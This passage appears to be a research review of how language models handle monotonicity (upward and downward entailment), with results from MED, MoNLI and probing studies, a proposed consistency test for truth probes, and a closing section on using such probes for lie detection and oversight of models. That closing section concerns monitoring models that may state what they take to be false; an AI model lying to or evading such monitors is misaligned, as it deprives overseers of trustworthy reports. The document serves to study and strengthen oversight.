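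Even BERT's high upward score is weak evidence that it tracked direction. In most upward inferences in MED, removing words preserves truth, so a model could do well by assuming that a shorter sentence follows from a longer one. Sentences with "and" and "or" separate this shortcut from real monotonicity reasoning. "Every man sang" entails "Every man sang or danced", for example, although the second sentence is longer and the position is upward-entailing. BERT's scores before HELP fit the shortcut closely:

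| Items | What preserves truth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Upward, with "and" | removing words | 94.3% |
| Downward, with "or" | removing words | 80.4% |
| Downward, with "and" | adding words | 24.5% |
| Upward, with "or" | adding words | 4.2% |

The shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because BERT also scored 81.0% on upward items that depend on relations between words, such as "rock" and "music". But replacing only one word in a sentence is a better test of whether a model combines such relations with the direction of the context.

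### Replacing one word, with and without "not"

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built MoNLI to test upward and downward entailment in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". Each pair of sentences appears in both orders, so exactly half the examples are entailments. Of the 2,678 examples, 1,202 contain "not".

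BERT, trained on SNLI, was right on 94.4% of the examples without "not" and 2.2% of those with it. Its answers evidently reflected the fact that flowers are plants but not the effect of the negation. Truth probes trained only on affirmative statements show a similar reversal, but here the model's own answers were reversed.

SNLI contains only 38 examples with negation in both sentences, so BERT had little opportunity to learn the rule. Adding MultiNLI, with about 18,000 such examples, made almost no difference, probably because few of them are downward inferences.

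Geiger and colleagues then trained BERT further on MoNLI examples with "not", using nouns such as "food" and "tree", and tested it on examples with different nouns, such as "dog" and "building". Accuracy rose to 90.0%, so BERT hadn't simply memorized the answer for each pair of words. It still scored 90.5% on SNLI, which means it hadn't learned to reverse its answers everywhere.

### Swapping internal states

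A simple algorithm solves MoNLI perfectly. It finds the relation between the two nouns, reverses that relation if the sentence contains "not", and returns the result. To test whether BERT does the same, Geiger and colleagues first trained linear probes to predict the noun relation from BERT's activations at three positions in each of the 12 layers: the noun in the premise, the noun in the hypothesis, and a marker at the start of the input that BERT uses for its final answer. The probes predicted the relation accurately everywhere except at the marker in the first two layers.

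However, information can be present in a model without affecting its answer. Geiger and colleagues therefore replaced the vector at one location with the vector from another example:

1. Run BERT on an example with "not" in which "trees" becomes "elms". Elms are trees, so "not" makes this an entailment.
2. Run it on an example in which "pugs" becomes "dogs", and save the vector at the chosen location.
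3. Run the first example again, replacing its vector at that location with the saved one, and let the later layers continue as normal.
4. Compare the new answer with the algorithm's prediction.

If the location stores the noun relation, the saved vector should indicate a change from specific to general, such as from pugs to dogs. The sentence still contains "not", so BERT should now predict that the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. If the saved vector comes from an example with the same relation as the first, the prediction should stay the same.

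After preliminary tests, they chose the vector over the hypothesis noun in layer 3. BERT's attention runs in both directions across the whole input, so this vector can contain information about both nouns. They made about seven million swaps, one for every pair of examples, and searched for groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. If swaps affected the answers at random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 members would be less than one hundred-millionth.

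This is good evidence that BERT used the noun relation in some cases, but even the largest group covers less than 4% of MoNLI and only 13 of the dataset's 69 more-specific nouns. The test was strict, though, since a group of 98 requires about 9,500 successful swaps. The test also covered only one location and replaced the entire vector there, including any information unrelated to the noun relation.

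*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a more precise swap, which replaces only part of the vector. If h₁ is the original vector and h₂ the saved one, the new vector is

h₁ + B·Bᵀ·(h₂ − h₁),

where the columns of B are directions at right angles to one another, chosen by training. Suppose h₁ is (3, 1), h₂ is (−2, 5) and B contains only the first axis. The new vector is then (−2, 1), which takes its first number from h₂ and keeps its second from h₁.

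With this method, a BERT model trained on MoNLI matched the algorithm perfectly. In layer 9, one set of 256 directions behaved like the noun relation and another set like the presence of "not". The perfect match was measured on the examples used to choose the directions, so it may be somewhat inflated.

But the directions that seemed to represent the relation could be divided almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each noun. BERT may therefore have stored both "trees" and "elms", but not which is more general. It would still need to compare them later to answer correctly, but there may be no general "more specific than" feature at this point for a probe to find.

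### Probing for direction and word relations separately

MoNLI's only downward-entailing word is "not", so it can't show whether a model represents the direction of entailment in general. Rozanova and colleagues used their sentences with a gap where terms are inserted. From the model's vectors for both terms, they trained one set of probes to predict whether the context was upward or downward entailing, and another to predict the relation between the terms. No sentence or pair of terms appeared in both the training and test data.

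A flexible enough probe could memorize its training examples. To guard against this, Rozanova and colleagues also trained each probe on randomly assigned labels, and reported the accuracy of whichever probe did best relative to its performance on those labels. They tested BERT and two later transformers, RoBERTa and BART:

| Model and training | Direction probe | Word-relation probe | Model's accuracy on MED |
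|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 59% | 84% | 46% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI and HELP | 84% | 76% | 78% |
| BART, MultiNLI | 70% | 64% | 47% |
| BART, MultiNLI and HELP | 73% | 70% | 77% |
| BERT, SNLI | 73% | 51% | 49% |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 73% | 51% | 46% |

Always choosing the most common label would score about 51% on direction and 40% on word relations. Before training on HELP, RoBERTa's activations therefore carried a lot of information about how the terms were related but little about direction. Its errors were consistent with this, since it treated downward-entailing contexts as upward-entailing.

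Rozanova and colleagues conclude that a clear representation of direction matters for performance. RoBERTa's results support that, but BART's and BERT's are less convincing. BART's accuracy on MED rose by 30 points after training on HELP, while its direction probe improved by only three points. BERT's direction probe was as accurate as BART's, yet BERT did no better than guessing on MED.

### Why "any" is a clue

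Words such as "any" and "ever", called negative polarity items, can be used to test whether a model tracks the direction of entailment without asking it to judge inferences. As a rough rule, they are acceptable only in downward-entailing contexts, so "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is grammatical but "Mary ate any cookies" is not. Tracking direction helps predict where these words can occur, so training a model to predict the next word could lead it to track direction.

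Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, studied this in small models of an older type, which process text one word at a time and carry information forward in a running state. They compared sentences that differ mainly in the direction of entailment, such as those that begin "No teacher" and "Some teacher". A linear probe trained on the state just before a word like "any" or "ever" distinguished the two directions with 97% accuracy.

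The probe could have learned a separate rule for each kind of sentence. To check, Jumelet and colleagues trained probes on eight kinds of sentence and tested them on a ninth:

| Kind of sentence left out of training | Example of a downward-entailing word | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Negative determiners | no | 97% |
| Adverbs | rarely | 93% |
| Sentence negation | not | 91% |
| Conditionals | if | 81% |
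| Quantifiers | every | 78% |

The models therefore seem to represent "no", "rarely" and "not" in a similar way. This similarity didn't depend on having seen negative polarity items such as "any". When Jumelet and colleagues removed every sentence containing one from the models' training text, the main probe still scored 95%.

They also tested whether the models use the same information to predict words such as "any" and "ever". A model's output layer has one list of weights for each word it can predict. They ranked all 50,000 words by how closely their weights matched the direction probe's. The median rank of 11 words like "any" and "ever" was 9, so the probe and the model's predictions of these words rely on closely related information.

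The models could also apply what they had learned to new contexts. Jumelet and colleagues trained models on text in which no negative polarity item followed an adverb such as "rarely". These models still gave negative polarity items a higher probability after "rarely" than after words like "sometimes" in 81% of cases, compared with 88% for models trained on the full text.

Direction was surprisingly easy to read in these small models, given that RoBERTa's probe reached only 59%. Differences between the tests may explain this. Jumelet and colleagues used nine kinds of sentence and probed at the point where predicting the next word required this information. Rozanova and colleagues used more varied sentences and probed the inserted nouns, in a model that had been further trained on inference problems with few downward examples.

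Knowing where words like "any" and "ever" can occur also doesn't require knowing what follows from the sentence. "Did the boy ever listen?" is grammatical, although a question doesn't entail anything in the ordinary sense. Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether their models had learned which inferences are valid or some other property common to the contexts that allow these words.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

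The scores on MED and MoNLI come from models that are now several generations old, and a literature search found no scores on either dataset for models from 2025 or 2026. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) uses MED for another purpose, to check a rule-based program that labels each position as upward-entailing, downward-entailing or neither. The program agreed with MED on 88.3% of items, even after two rounds of revising its rules against the dataset. Its main new error was labeling too many upward-entailing positions as neither because of the word "only".

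The best recent evidence about how models draw such inferences internally is limited to negation. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, gave models one or three assumptions, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and asked whether a claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined. They propose that a model checks whether an assumption and the claim describe the same event, and then whether both are affirmative or both negated. Write m = 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't. Let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The answer then depends on

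r = m · p(assumption) · p(claim),

where +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means undetermined.

With three assumptions, Qwen3-8B answered 98.9% of questions correctly, and Phi-4 Mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, answered 89.4% correctly. Both are open models of modest size. Doan and colleagues tested seven such models, and four scored below 60% when no assumption matched the claim.

Doan and colleagues then used the same kind of partial swap as the 2023 work on BERT. They started with questions whose answer was "undetermined" because the events didn't match. Swapping in only the part of the vector that represented a match, or only the part that represented whether the two statements agreed in polarity, produced the intended "true" or "false" answer at most 12.5% of the time. Swapping in both produced it 63% to 98% of the time. The model therefore seems to combine the two kinds of information,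 as the formula suggests.

The directions for polarity agreement came from sentences with "did not", but they also worked for "never" and "failed to". However, when the events match and the polarities agree, the answer is always "true", so these directions may just represent the answer the model is about to give.

The formula does not account for monotonicity. Doan and colleagues point out that it wrongly predicts "undetermined" for the assumption "No one visited PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA", because "no one" and "John" don't match. It would also wrongly predict "undetermined" for "John owns a poodle" and "John does not own a dog". Qwen may well answer such questions correctly, but it would need a mechanism beyond the formula to do so.

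Recent evidence also covers generics, which are generalizations without a quantifier, such as "Birds fly". Generics tolerate exceptions, such as penguins in this case. We can reasonably conclude from "Birds fly" that white birds fly, but only "All birds fly" would guarantee it.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics. Several leading models did well at drawing reasonable conclusions, but most models either failed to distinguish a reasonable conclusion from a guaranteed one or treated generics as if they began with "all".

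Asking the models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy. Among models that had scored above 75% without it, the average drop was 11 points. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason to keep generics out of tests of strict entailment. A model that misinterprets "Birds fly" as "All birds fly" may still draw inferences that are consistent with that misreading.

### Truth probes and words other than "not"

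None of these studies tested whether truth readings respect downward entailment. The direction probes classify contexts, and the other experiments measure models' answers. The closest tests of truth probes are by Bao and colleagues, on "and" and "or", and by Poulis and colleagues, on counting. Truth probes may also fail on "no", "few", "at most" or "without", but this is a conjecture based on their failures with "not".

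The conjecture is plausible. "No dogs barked" is the negation of "Some dogs barked", and "At most three dogs barked" is the negation of "At least four dogs barked". A probe that detects whether terms belong together, and so scores "Paris is not in France" as true, would probably make the same mistake with "No salmon are fish". Words that are less obviously negative than "not" could cause more trouble, as "few" did for BERT.

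But a probe trained on "not" might still handle some of these words. Jumelet and colleagues' direction probe worked on "no" without being trained on it, and Doan and colleagues' directions carried over from "did not" to "failed to". If larger models group downward-entailing words together in the same way, a truth direction that handles "not" could also handle "no".

"At most" and "without" raise further problems. A probe could fail on "at most three" because of the number rather than the direction of entailment, since Poulis and colleagues found that probes can do no better than chance when a statement requires counting. "Without" usually negates only part of a sentence. "Anna left without a coat" still affirms that Anna left, so a probe that reversed its output for the whole sentence would also be wrong.

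## How can monotonicity be used to test a truth probe?

A researcher can use monotonicity to test a truth probe by replacing one noun in a sentence with a more general or more specific one and checking whether the probe's reading moves in the direction logic allows. A probe that ignores the word "no" should fail on sentences with "no" but pass on the same sentences with "some". The test described below is a proposal, though most of its parts come from published work on inference and consistency checks.

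### The inequality and its closest published relative

Let a be a more specific term than b, as "dog" is than "mammal", and let C[a] be the sentence C with a in its gap. Coherent readings satisfy

- p(C[a]) ≤ p(C[b]) if the gap is upward-entailing,
- p(C[b]) ≤ p(C[a]) if the gap is downward-entailing.

In both cases one statement is a premise, s, and the other is its consequence, t, so the rule is p(s) ≤ p(t).

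*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (July 2026) calls this rule entailment monotonicity and makes it an axiom for confidence scores. The researchers asked a Qwen model each two-step question 16 times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. They then gave the model the answer to the first step and measured its confidence on the second step alone. On 31% of the questions, the model was more confident about the whole question than about the second step.

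The scores came from sampled answers, not activations. The entailment came from how the questions were built, and the test didn't compare upward-entailing with downward-entailing contexts.

The 31% may also overstate the incoherence, because new information can lower a model's confidence without making it incoherent. Suppose the model is asked where a film's director was born, and is wrongly sure that Steven Spielberg directed it. It will be confident of the birthplace, but can reasonably become less confident on learning that the director was someone obscure. Replacing "mammals" with "dogs" in a statement adds no such information, so new information can't explain why a probe breaks the rule.

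### One item worked through

"No mammals fly" is false because bats fly. It entails "No dogs fly", which is true. A probe that tracks truth should therefore give the premise a low reading and the consequence a high one.

A probe that ignores "no" and detects only how well the noun and the verb go together might give "No mammals fly" a reading of 0.80 and "No dogs fly" 0.05. The first sentence entails the second, so its reading should not be higher, but it is higher by 0.75.

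The same probe passes if "some" replaces "no". "Some dogs fly" entails "Some mammals fly", and as the entailment requires, the first sentence's reading (0.05) is no higher than the second's (0.80). Comparing the "no" and "some" results is more informative than either result alone, because the nouns and the verb are the same in both tests.

### What four kinds of probe would predict

Different shortcuts produce violations in different places. The table gives hypothetical readings for four probes, with the premise first, the consequence second, and violations in bold.

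| Premise and consequence | Tracks truth | Reverses on "not" only | Reverses in every downward-entailing context | Tracks familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some dogs fly → Some mammals fly | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.80 | **0.70, 0.40** |
| Not every dog flies → Not every mammal flies | 0.95, 0.95 | **0.95, 0.20** | 0.05, 0.80 | **0.70, 0.40** |
| There are not any mammals that fly → There are not any dogs that fly | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.20, 0.95 | 0.20, 0.95 | 0.40, 0.70 |
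| No mammals fly → No dogs fly | 0.05, 0.95 | **0.80, 0.05** | 0.20, 0.95 | 0.40, 0.70 |
| At most three mammals fly → At most three dogs fly | 0.05, 0.95 | **0.80, 0.05** | 0.20, 0.95 | 0.40, 0.70 |
| Every mammal flies → Every dog flies | 0.05, 0.05 | **0.80, 0.05** | 0.20, 0.95 | 0.40, 0.70 |

The two probes in the middle columns start from the same associations, 0.80 for mammals and 0.05 for dogs, and subtract the reading from 1 when they detect a reversal. The probe that responds only to "not" handles "not any" correctly. It fails on "no", "at most" and "every", which reverse the direction of entailment without the word "not". It also fails on "not every", where the reversals from "not" and "every" cancel for the noun.

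The familiarity probe scores sentences about dogs above sentences about mammals because "dog" is the more common word, so its violations all fall in upward-entailing contexts. With "penguin" and "bird", the more general word is the more common one, so the violations would fall in downward-entailing contexts instead. A test therefore needs both kinds of noun pair. If it used only pairs like "dog" and "mammal", a familiarity probe would pass every downward-entailing item.

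The probe that reverses in every downward-entailing context passes all six rows, even though it gives "Every dog flies" a reading of 0.95. It would also pass a negation test, because its readings for "Every dog flies" and "Not every dog flies" sum to 1. A probe can therefore be coherent on both tests without tracking truth. This probe fails when the quantifier changes, because "Every dog flies" entails "Some dogs fly", given that there are dogs, but its readings for the two are 0.95 and 0.05. The test should therefore swap quantifiers as well as nouns.

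### Measuring violations

Three measures cover the test:

- **Hard violation:** the probe labels s true and t false.
- **Soft violation:** max(0, p(s) − p(t)).
- **Negation gap:** p(s) + p(not s) − 1.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) requires a measure of inconsistency to be zero exactly when the forecasts are consistent. The soft violation meets this requirement for a pair of readings, but hard violations miss some inconsistent pairs. For example, readings of 0.95 for the premise and 0.60 for the consequence break the rule, yet there is no hard violation because both labels are "true".

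*Beyond Calibration* (2026), which tests whether a decision model's yes-or-no answers obey the probability axioms, averages the signed negation gap to see whether the model leans towards "yes". But gaps with opposite signs can cancel. The probe that ignores "no" has a gap of +0.60 for "Some mammals fly" and "No mammals fly", and −0.90 for "Some dogs fly" and "No dogs fly". The average gap is only −0.15, while the average absolute gap is 0.75, so a study should report both.

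Entailment can also reveal an error that negation can't. If a probe has truth and falsehood exactly swapped, its readings for a statement and its negation still sum to 1. But it would label "No mammals fly" true and "No dogs fly" false, even though the first entails the second. Only pairs with a false premise and a true consequence reveal the swap, so a good test needs many of them. If both statements are true, or both false, the swapped probe gives them the same label, which is consistent with the entailment.

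Coherent pairs don't always fit together in one overall probability distribution, as Dies and colleagues caution about their own pairwise test. A chain of nested terms avoids the problem. If the readings for "Some poodles fly", "Some dogs fly" and "Some mammals fly" never fall along the chain, one distribution fits all three. (To construct it, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and count a statement as true whenever its reading is above that number.)

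### How many violations would chance produce?

Suppose a probe assigns labels at random, independently for each statement, and labels a share q of them true. The chance of a hard violation is the chance that s gets "true" and t gets "false":

q(1 − q).

If a probe labels a share q of statements true, the violation rate expected by chance is q(1 − q). This is 25% when q is 0.5, but only 9% when q is 0.9 or 0.1. A violation rate of 9% would therefore be good for a probe with q = 0.5 but no better than chance for one with q = 0.9. If the probe labels different shares of premises (q_s) and consequences (q_t) true, the chance rate is q_s(1 − q_t).

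The average soft violation expected by chance depends on how spread out the probe's readings are. If readings were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, it would be 1/6, or about 0.17. If they were evenly spread between 0.45 and 0.55 instead, it would be a tenth of that. A better baseline is the average recalculated from the probe's actual readings after pairing each premise with a randomly chosen consequence from the same kind of sentence.

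### A minimum error rate without labels

Each hard violation contains at least one mistake, because a true premise can't have a false consequence. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used this reasoning for programs that sort noun phrases into categories. If one program classifies something as a cat and another classifies it as not an animal, at least one of them is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to models whose answers people can't check. In their example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

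The step to an error rate is short. Let V be the share of pairs with a hard violation, e_s the probe's error rate on premises and e_t its error rate on consequences. Every violating pair has an error in s, in t or in both. The share of pairs with an error somewhere can't be more than the two error rates added together, so

V ≤ e_s + e_t.

If 20% of pairs are violations, the two error rates sum to at least 20%, so their average is at least 10% and the probe's accuracy on these statements is at most 90%. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing which statements are true. If a statement appears in several pairs, an error on it counts once for each appearance.

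A similar bound holds for soft violations. Let r(s) and r(t) be any coherent pair of probabilities, so that r(s) ≤ r(t). Then

|p(s) − r(s)| + |p(t) − r(t)| ≥ p(s) − p(t).

In the worked item, the probe's two readings must therefore be off by at least 0.75 in total from any coherent pair.

Both bounds assume only that the correct labels are coherent, not that they match the real world. So if the model's beliefs are coherent, the bounds apply to the probe's error in measuring those beliefs, even if some of them are false. The probe's output may be accurate, however, if the model's beliefs are incoherent.

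The hard bound can be very loose. In the worked item, both of the probe's labels are wrong, but the bound counts only one error. A violation rate of zero gives no lower limit on the error rate. Platanios and colleagues estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points on four datasets, but they also assumed that classifiers that agree are more likely to be right. That assumption is riskier for truth probes, since several probes on the same model may all detect the same wrong feature.

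### Ways to pass or fail for the wrong reason

A probe can pass a monotonicity test simply because its scores barely vary. A probe that always returns the same number never breaks the rule, and extreme scores have a similar effect. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, the Qwen model's stated confidence broke the rule on only 4.9% of questions, compared with 31% for its sampled confidence. The paper attributes the low figure to stated confidence being nearly always close to 1. To avoid this problem, *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests whether models' probability judgements obey the law of total probability, keeps only items whose correct probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

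Plain facts have probabilities of 0 or 1, so that filter would remove most test items for a truth probe. A better safeguard is to report how much the probe's reading rises from premise to consequence when the premise is false and the consequence is true. The rise should be close to 1 for a probe that tracks truth, and it is 0 for a probe that gives every statement the same reading.

The size of a soft violation also depends on how the probe converts its scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the probe's weights by ten pushes readings towards 0 and 1 and changes every soft violation, but keeps the readings in the same order. Bao and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a sigmoid to labelled statements, to get probabilities from one of their probes. A study should fit this scaling once for each probe, on separate data, and also report how often p(s) exceeds p(t) by any amount.

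*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies a probe trained on plain statements to text in a chat format. The truth direction still worked, but the scores shifted by a constant amount, so the paper reports differences between scores instead of their absolute values. A word like "no" could shift scores in the same way.

Swapping nouns is fairly safe from this problem because both statements in a pair have the same form, so a constant shift can't change which score is higher. The shift can still hide hard violations by pushing both scores to the same side of the cut-off. The negation gap and the comparison of "every" with "some" are less safe because their two statements differ in form.

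The cut-off matters even within one form. *Social Priors* reports that its probe had a median AUROC of 0.96 on new statements across 15 models. But at a cut-off that accepted only 1% of false statements, the probe accepted only half of the true ones. If those misses were independent, the probe would produce hard violations on a quarter of the pairs in which both statements are true. Researchers should therefore report hard violations at several cut-offs.

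**Word frequency and length.** Any property of the nouns alone can move the readings. To cancel it, compare "some" with "no" for the same two nouns. If z is the probe's score before the sigmoid, the crossover score is

X = [z(some b) − z(some a)] − [z(no b) − z(no a)].

Coherent readings make the first bracket zero or positive and the second zero or negative, so X can't be negative. If the probe responds only to how common or how long the nouns are, the brackets are equal and X is 0. A constant shift for "no" also cancels. In the worked item, a probe that ignores "no" has a crossover score of 0, while one that reads 0.95 for true sentences and 0.05 for false ones scores 11.8.

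Some combinations of words are more familiar than others, and the crossover score doesn't remove that effect. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, estimated familiarity from the probability that a model gave each next token. Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which summarizes those probabilities for a whole statement:

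PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)),

where u₁ to u_N are the statement's tokens. A surprising statement has a high perplexity. In the OLMo models, whose training text is public, Haller and colleagues found that perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences occurred in that text. A study could calculate the violation rate again using only pairs whose two statements have similar perplexity. If most violations disappear, unusual wording probably caused them.

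A classifier that sees only the text of a statement, and not the model's activations, can learn to rely on wording. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a text-only classifier scored 99% on statements that one number is larger than another, but got every "smaller than" statement wrong. A probe could learn the same sort of rule, so a text-only classifier should be put through the whole monotonicity test for comparison.

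*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a text-only control of this kind, built from short strings of characters, and trains probes on shuffled labels. In the monotonicity test, probes trained on shuffled labels would show how many violations an arbitrary direction in the same activations produces.

Another check is to run the same test on a model with random weights. Bao and colleagues' probes performed close to chance on such a model, but other tests can contain patterns that a probe could exploit. Geiger and colleagues trained a BERT model from random starting weights on their examples with "not", and it reached 62.3% accuracy on examples with new nouns. They took this as a sign that their dataset contained some statistical clues. If a probe on a random model has fewer monotonicity violations than expected by chance, the test sentences probably contain such clues too.

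### Does the model itself draw the inference?

A violation may reflect a gap in the model's knowledge. If a model doesn't know that dogs are mammals, it has no reason to connect the two statements. Researchers should therefore ask the model whether all dogs are mammals, whether each statement is true, and whether the premise entails the consequence. They can then compare its answers with the probe's readings:

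| Model's own answers | Probe's readings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Incoherent | The probe has missed a usable feature, or reads the wrong layer |
| Incoherent | Incoherent | The model may not handle the word, or may not know the facts |
| Incoherent | Coherent | Later layers lose the information, or the probe uses a shortcut |

These explanations are tentative because a model can work out an answer after the point where the probe reads its activations. A model that reasons at length before it answers has much more opportunity to do this than one that answers immediately, so the comparison should use immediate answers.

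Changing the probe's training data provides better evidence. If a probe trained on plain statements and statements with "not" fails on statements with "no", researchers can train a second probe on the same activations plus those from some "no" statements, using different nouns from the test. If the second probe passes, the model had a usable direction that the first probe missed.

### A full design

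The items need careful wording. For example, "have wings" is safer than "fly", because dogs fly in planes and newborn bats can't fly. Geiger and colleagues chose their substitute nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and discarded unnatural sentences. The same procedure would work here.

The main part of the test uses eight sentence forms. Each row of the table contains a statement and its negation:

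| Noun is in an upward-entailing position | Noun is in a downward-entailing position |
|---|---|
| Some dogs have wings | No dogs have wings |
| There are dogs that have wings | There are not any dogs that have wings |
| At least four dogs have wings | At most three dogs have wings |
| Not every dog has wings | Every dog has wings |

This arrangement gives the negation gaps without extra sentences. It also separates the word "not" from the direction of entailment, because "not" appears once in each column.

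Each form needs 200 combinations of two nouns and a predicate, in two groups of 100:

- In one group, nothing in the narrower category has the property, but some things in the wider one do. Dogs, mammals and wings are an example.
- In the other, everything in the narrower category has it, but not everything in the wider one does, as with bats, mammals and wings.

In half of each group, the more specific noun should be the more common word. The eight forms and 200 combinations give 1,600 entailment pairs, or 3,200 statements. Half of the pairs have a false premise and a true consequence, and exactly half of the statements are true.

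Smaller parts cover what the main forms leave out:

| Part | Entailment pairs | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Eight main forms | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| "Exactly four", same nouns and predicates | 0 | 400 |
| "Without" | 100 | 200 |
| Statements whose truth nobody knows | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 1,800 | 4,000 |

"Exactly four dogs have wings" and "Exactly four mammals have wings" are both false, and neither entails the other. If a probe gives them consistently different readings, the difference must come from something other than truth, such as the familiarity of the nouns. The overall level of the readings is harder to interpret because "exactly four" is non-monotone, and *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) reports that machine learning models learn quantifiers more easily the more monotone they are.

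"Without" needs its own sentences because it usually applies to only part of a statement. For example, "All ducks swim without limbs" entails "All ducks swim without arms". The first is false because ducks paddle with their feet, but the second is true.

The training data can follow the recipe in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which uses four datasets of 400 statements each. Half of these 1,600 statements should contain "not", because a probe trained only on affirmative statements may reverse its labels on negated ones, for reasons that earlier studies have established. None should share a noun with the test statements. A second probe would also train on 400 more statements that use the test's quantifiers but different nouns.

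Researchers should probe every layer, since Poulis and colleagues found that the same kind of probe can reverse in early layers and work in later ones. They should also choose the main layer before looking at any violations. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* keeps layers where the probe has an AUROC of at least 0.95 on its training data, then checks them by training on three datasets and testing on the fourth. The held-out check would be the better way to choose a layer.

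The design predicts quite different hard violation rates for different probes, using a cut-off of 0.5:

| Probe | Upward-entailing forms | Downward-entailing forms | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks truth | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random labels, half of them true | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Detects association only | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Truth and falsehood swapped | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The association probe here labels both "mammals have wings" and "bats have wings" true and "dogs have wings" false, whatever the quantifier. Its overall rate is the same as for random labels, so researchers need to report each form separately. With 200 pairs per form, a measured rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points if the pairs were independent. Pairs about similar animals aren't independent, so the real margin would be somewhat wider. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole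 groups of related nouns to calculate the margin.

Researchers should also choose the test items in advance. When Fluri and colleagues looked for chess positions that a strong chess program evaluated inconsistently, a targeted search found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A targeted search is a good way to find a probe's weaknesses, but the resulting failure rate is a poor guide to how often the probe fails on ordinary statements.

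Small differences between readings may also be noise. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a neutral sentence before each question and measured how much the model's answers changed. Putting a neutral sentence before a test statement would show how much a probe's reading shifts when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers could then separately count the soft violations larger than that shift.

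The 100 pairs of unknown truth most resemble real oversight, because nobody can check the probe's labels directly. To interpret a probe's violation rate on these pairs, researchers need to know how closely violation rate tracks accuracy, which they can measure on the 1,600 labelled pairs. The relationship may vary by topic. Wu and colleagues found that the stability of a model's answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.92 on simple arithmetic problems, but only 0.60 on high school statistics.

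## How coherent must readings be to support lie detection and oversight?

How coherent the readings must be depends on what an overseer uses them for. A probe that chooses which replies a person should check can be useful even if its readings are often incoherent, but one whose verdicts nobody can check should almost never break a rule of logic. Coherence isn't enough to detect lies, because the overseer also needs to know whether the model is sincerely asserting what it says.

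### What would make a reading a belief?

A lie is a statement that the speaker takes to be false. Detecting lies with a truth probe therefore assumes that a model takes some statements to be true and others false, and that the probe can tell which. Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria that a representation inside a model should meet before we treat it as a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
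- **Coherence:** it obeys logic and the probability axioms, stays the same when a claim is reworded, and covers claims built with words such as "and".
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across topics.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when working out what to say.

They require accuracy because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. This requirement applies only to suitable questions. Someone learning to interpret a stranger's language would start by assuming that the stranger is right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy.

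Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and seeing whether the model then acts as if it had a false belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

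They give three reasons for requiring coherence:

- Theories of rational belief generally require it, and a model's beliefs should resemble rational ones if they are to explain its success.
- A measurement shouldn't change when we make it in a slightly different way, for example by swapping the two halves of "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- If a probe gives very different readings for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", we can't say what the model believes.

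Consistent measurement matters most for oversight because the requirement applies whether or not models have beliefs. If a thermometer's Celsius and Fahrenheit readings correspond to different temperatures, we know it is faulty without knowing how warm the room is.

All four criteria can be met to different degrees. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, but they are coherent enough for the idea of belief to be useful, and Herrmann and Levinstein apply the same standard to models. They don't say how much coherence is enough, or whether a model's beliefs should stay stable over the course of a conversation, which matters to anyone overseeing a model that works on a long task.

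*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested models against all four criteria, using linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence that the models use these representations. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across topics. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads, so probing them may work better than probing the residual stream.

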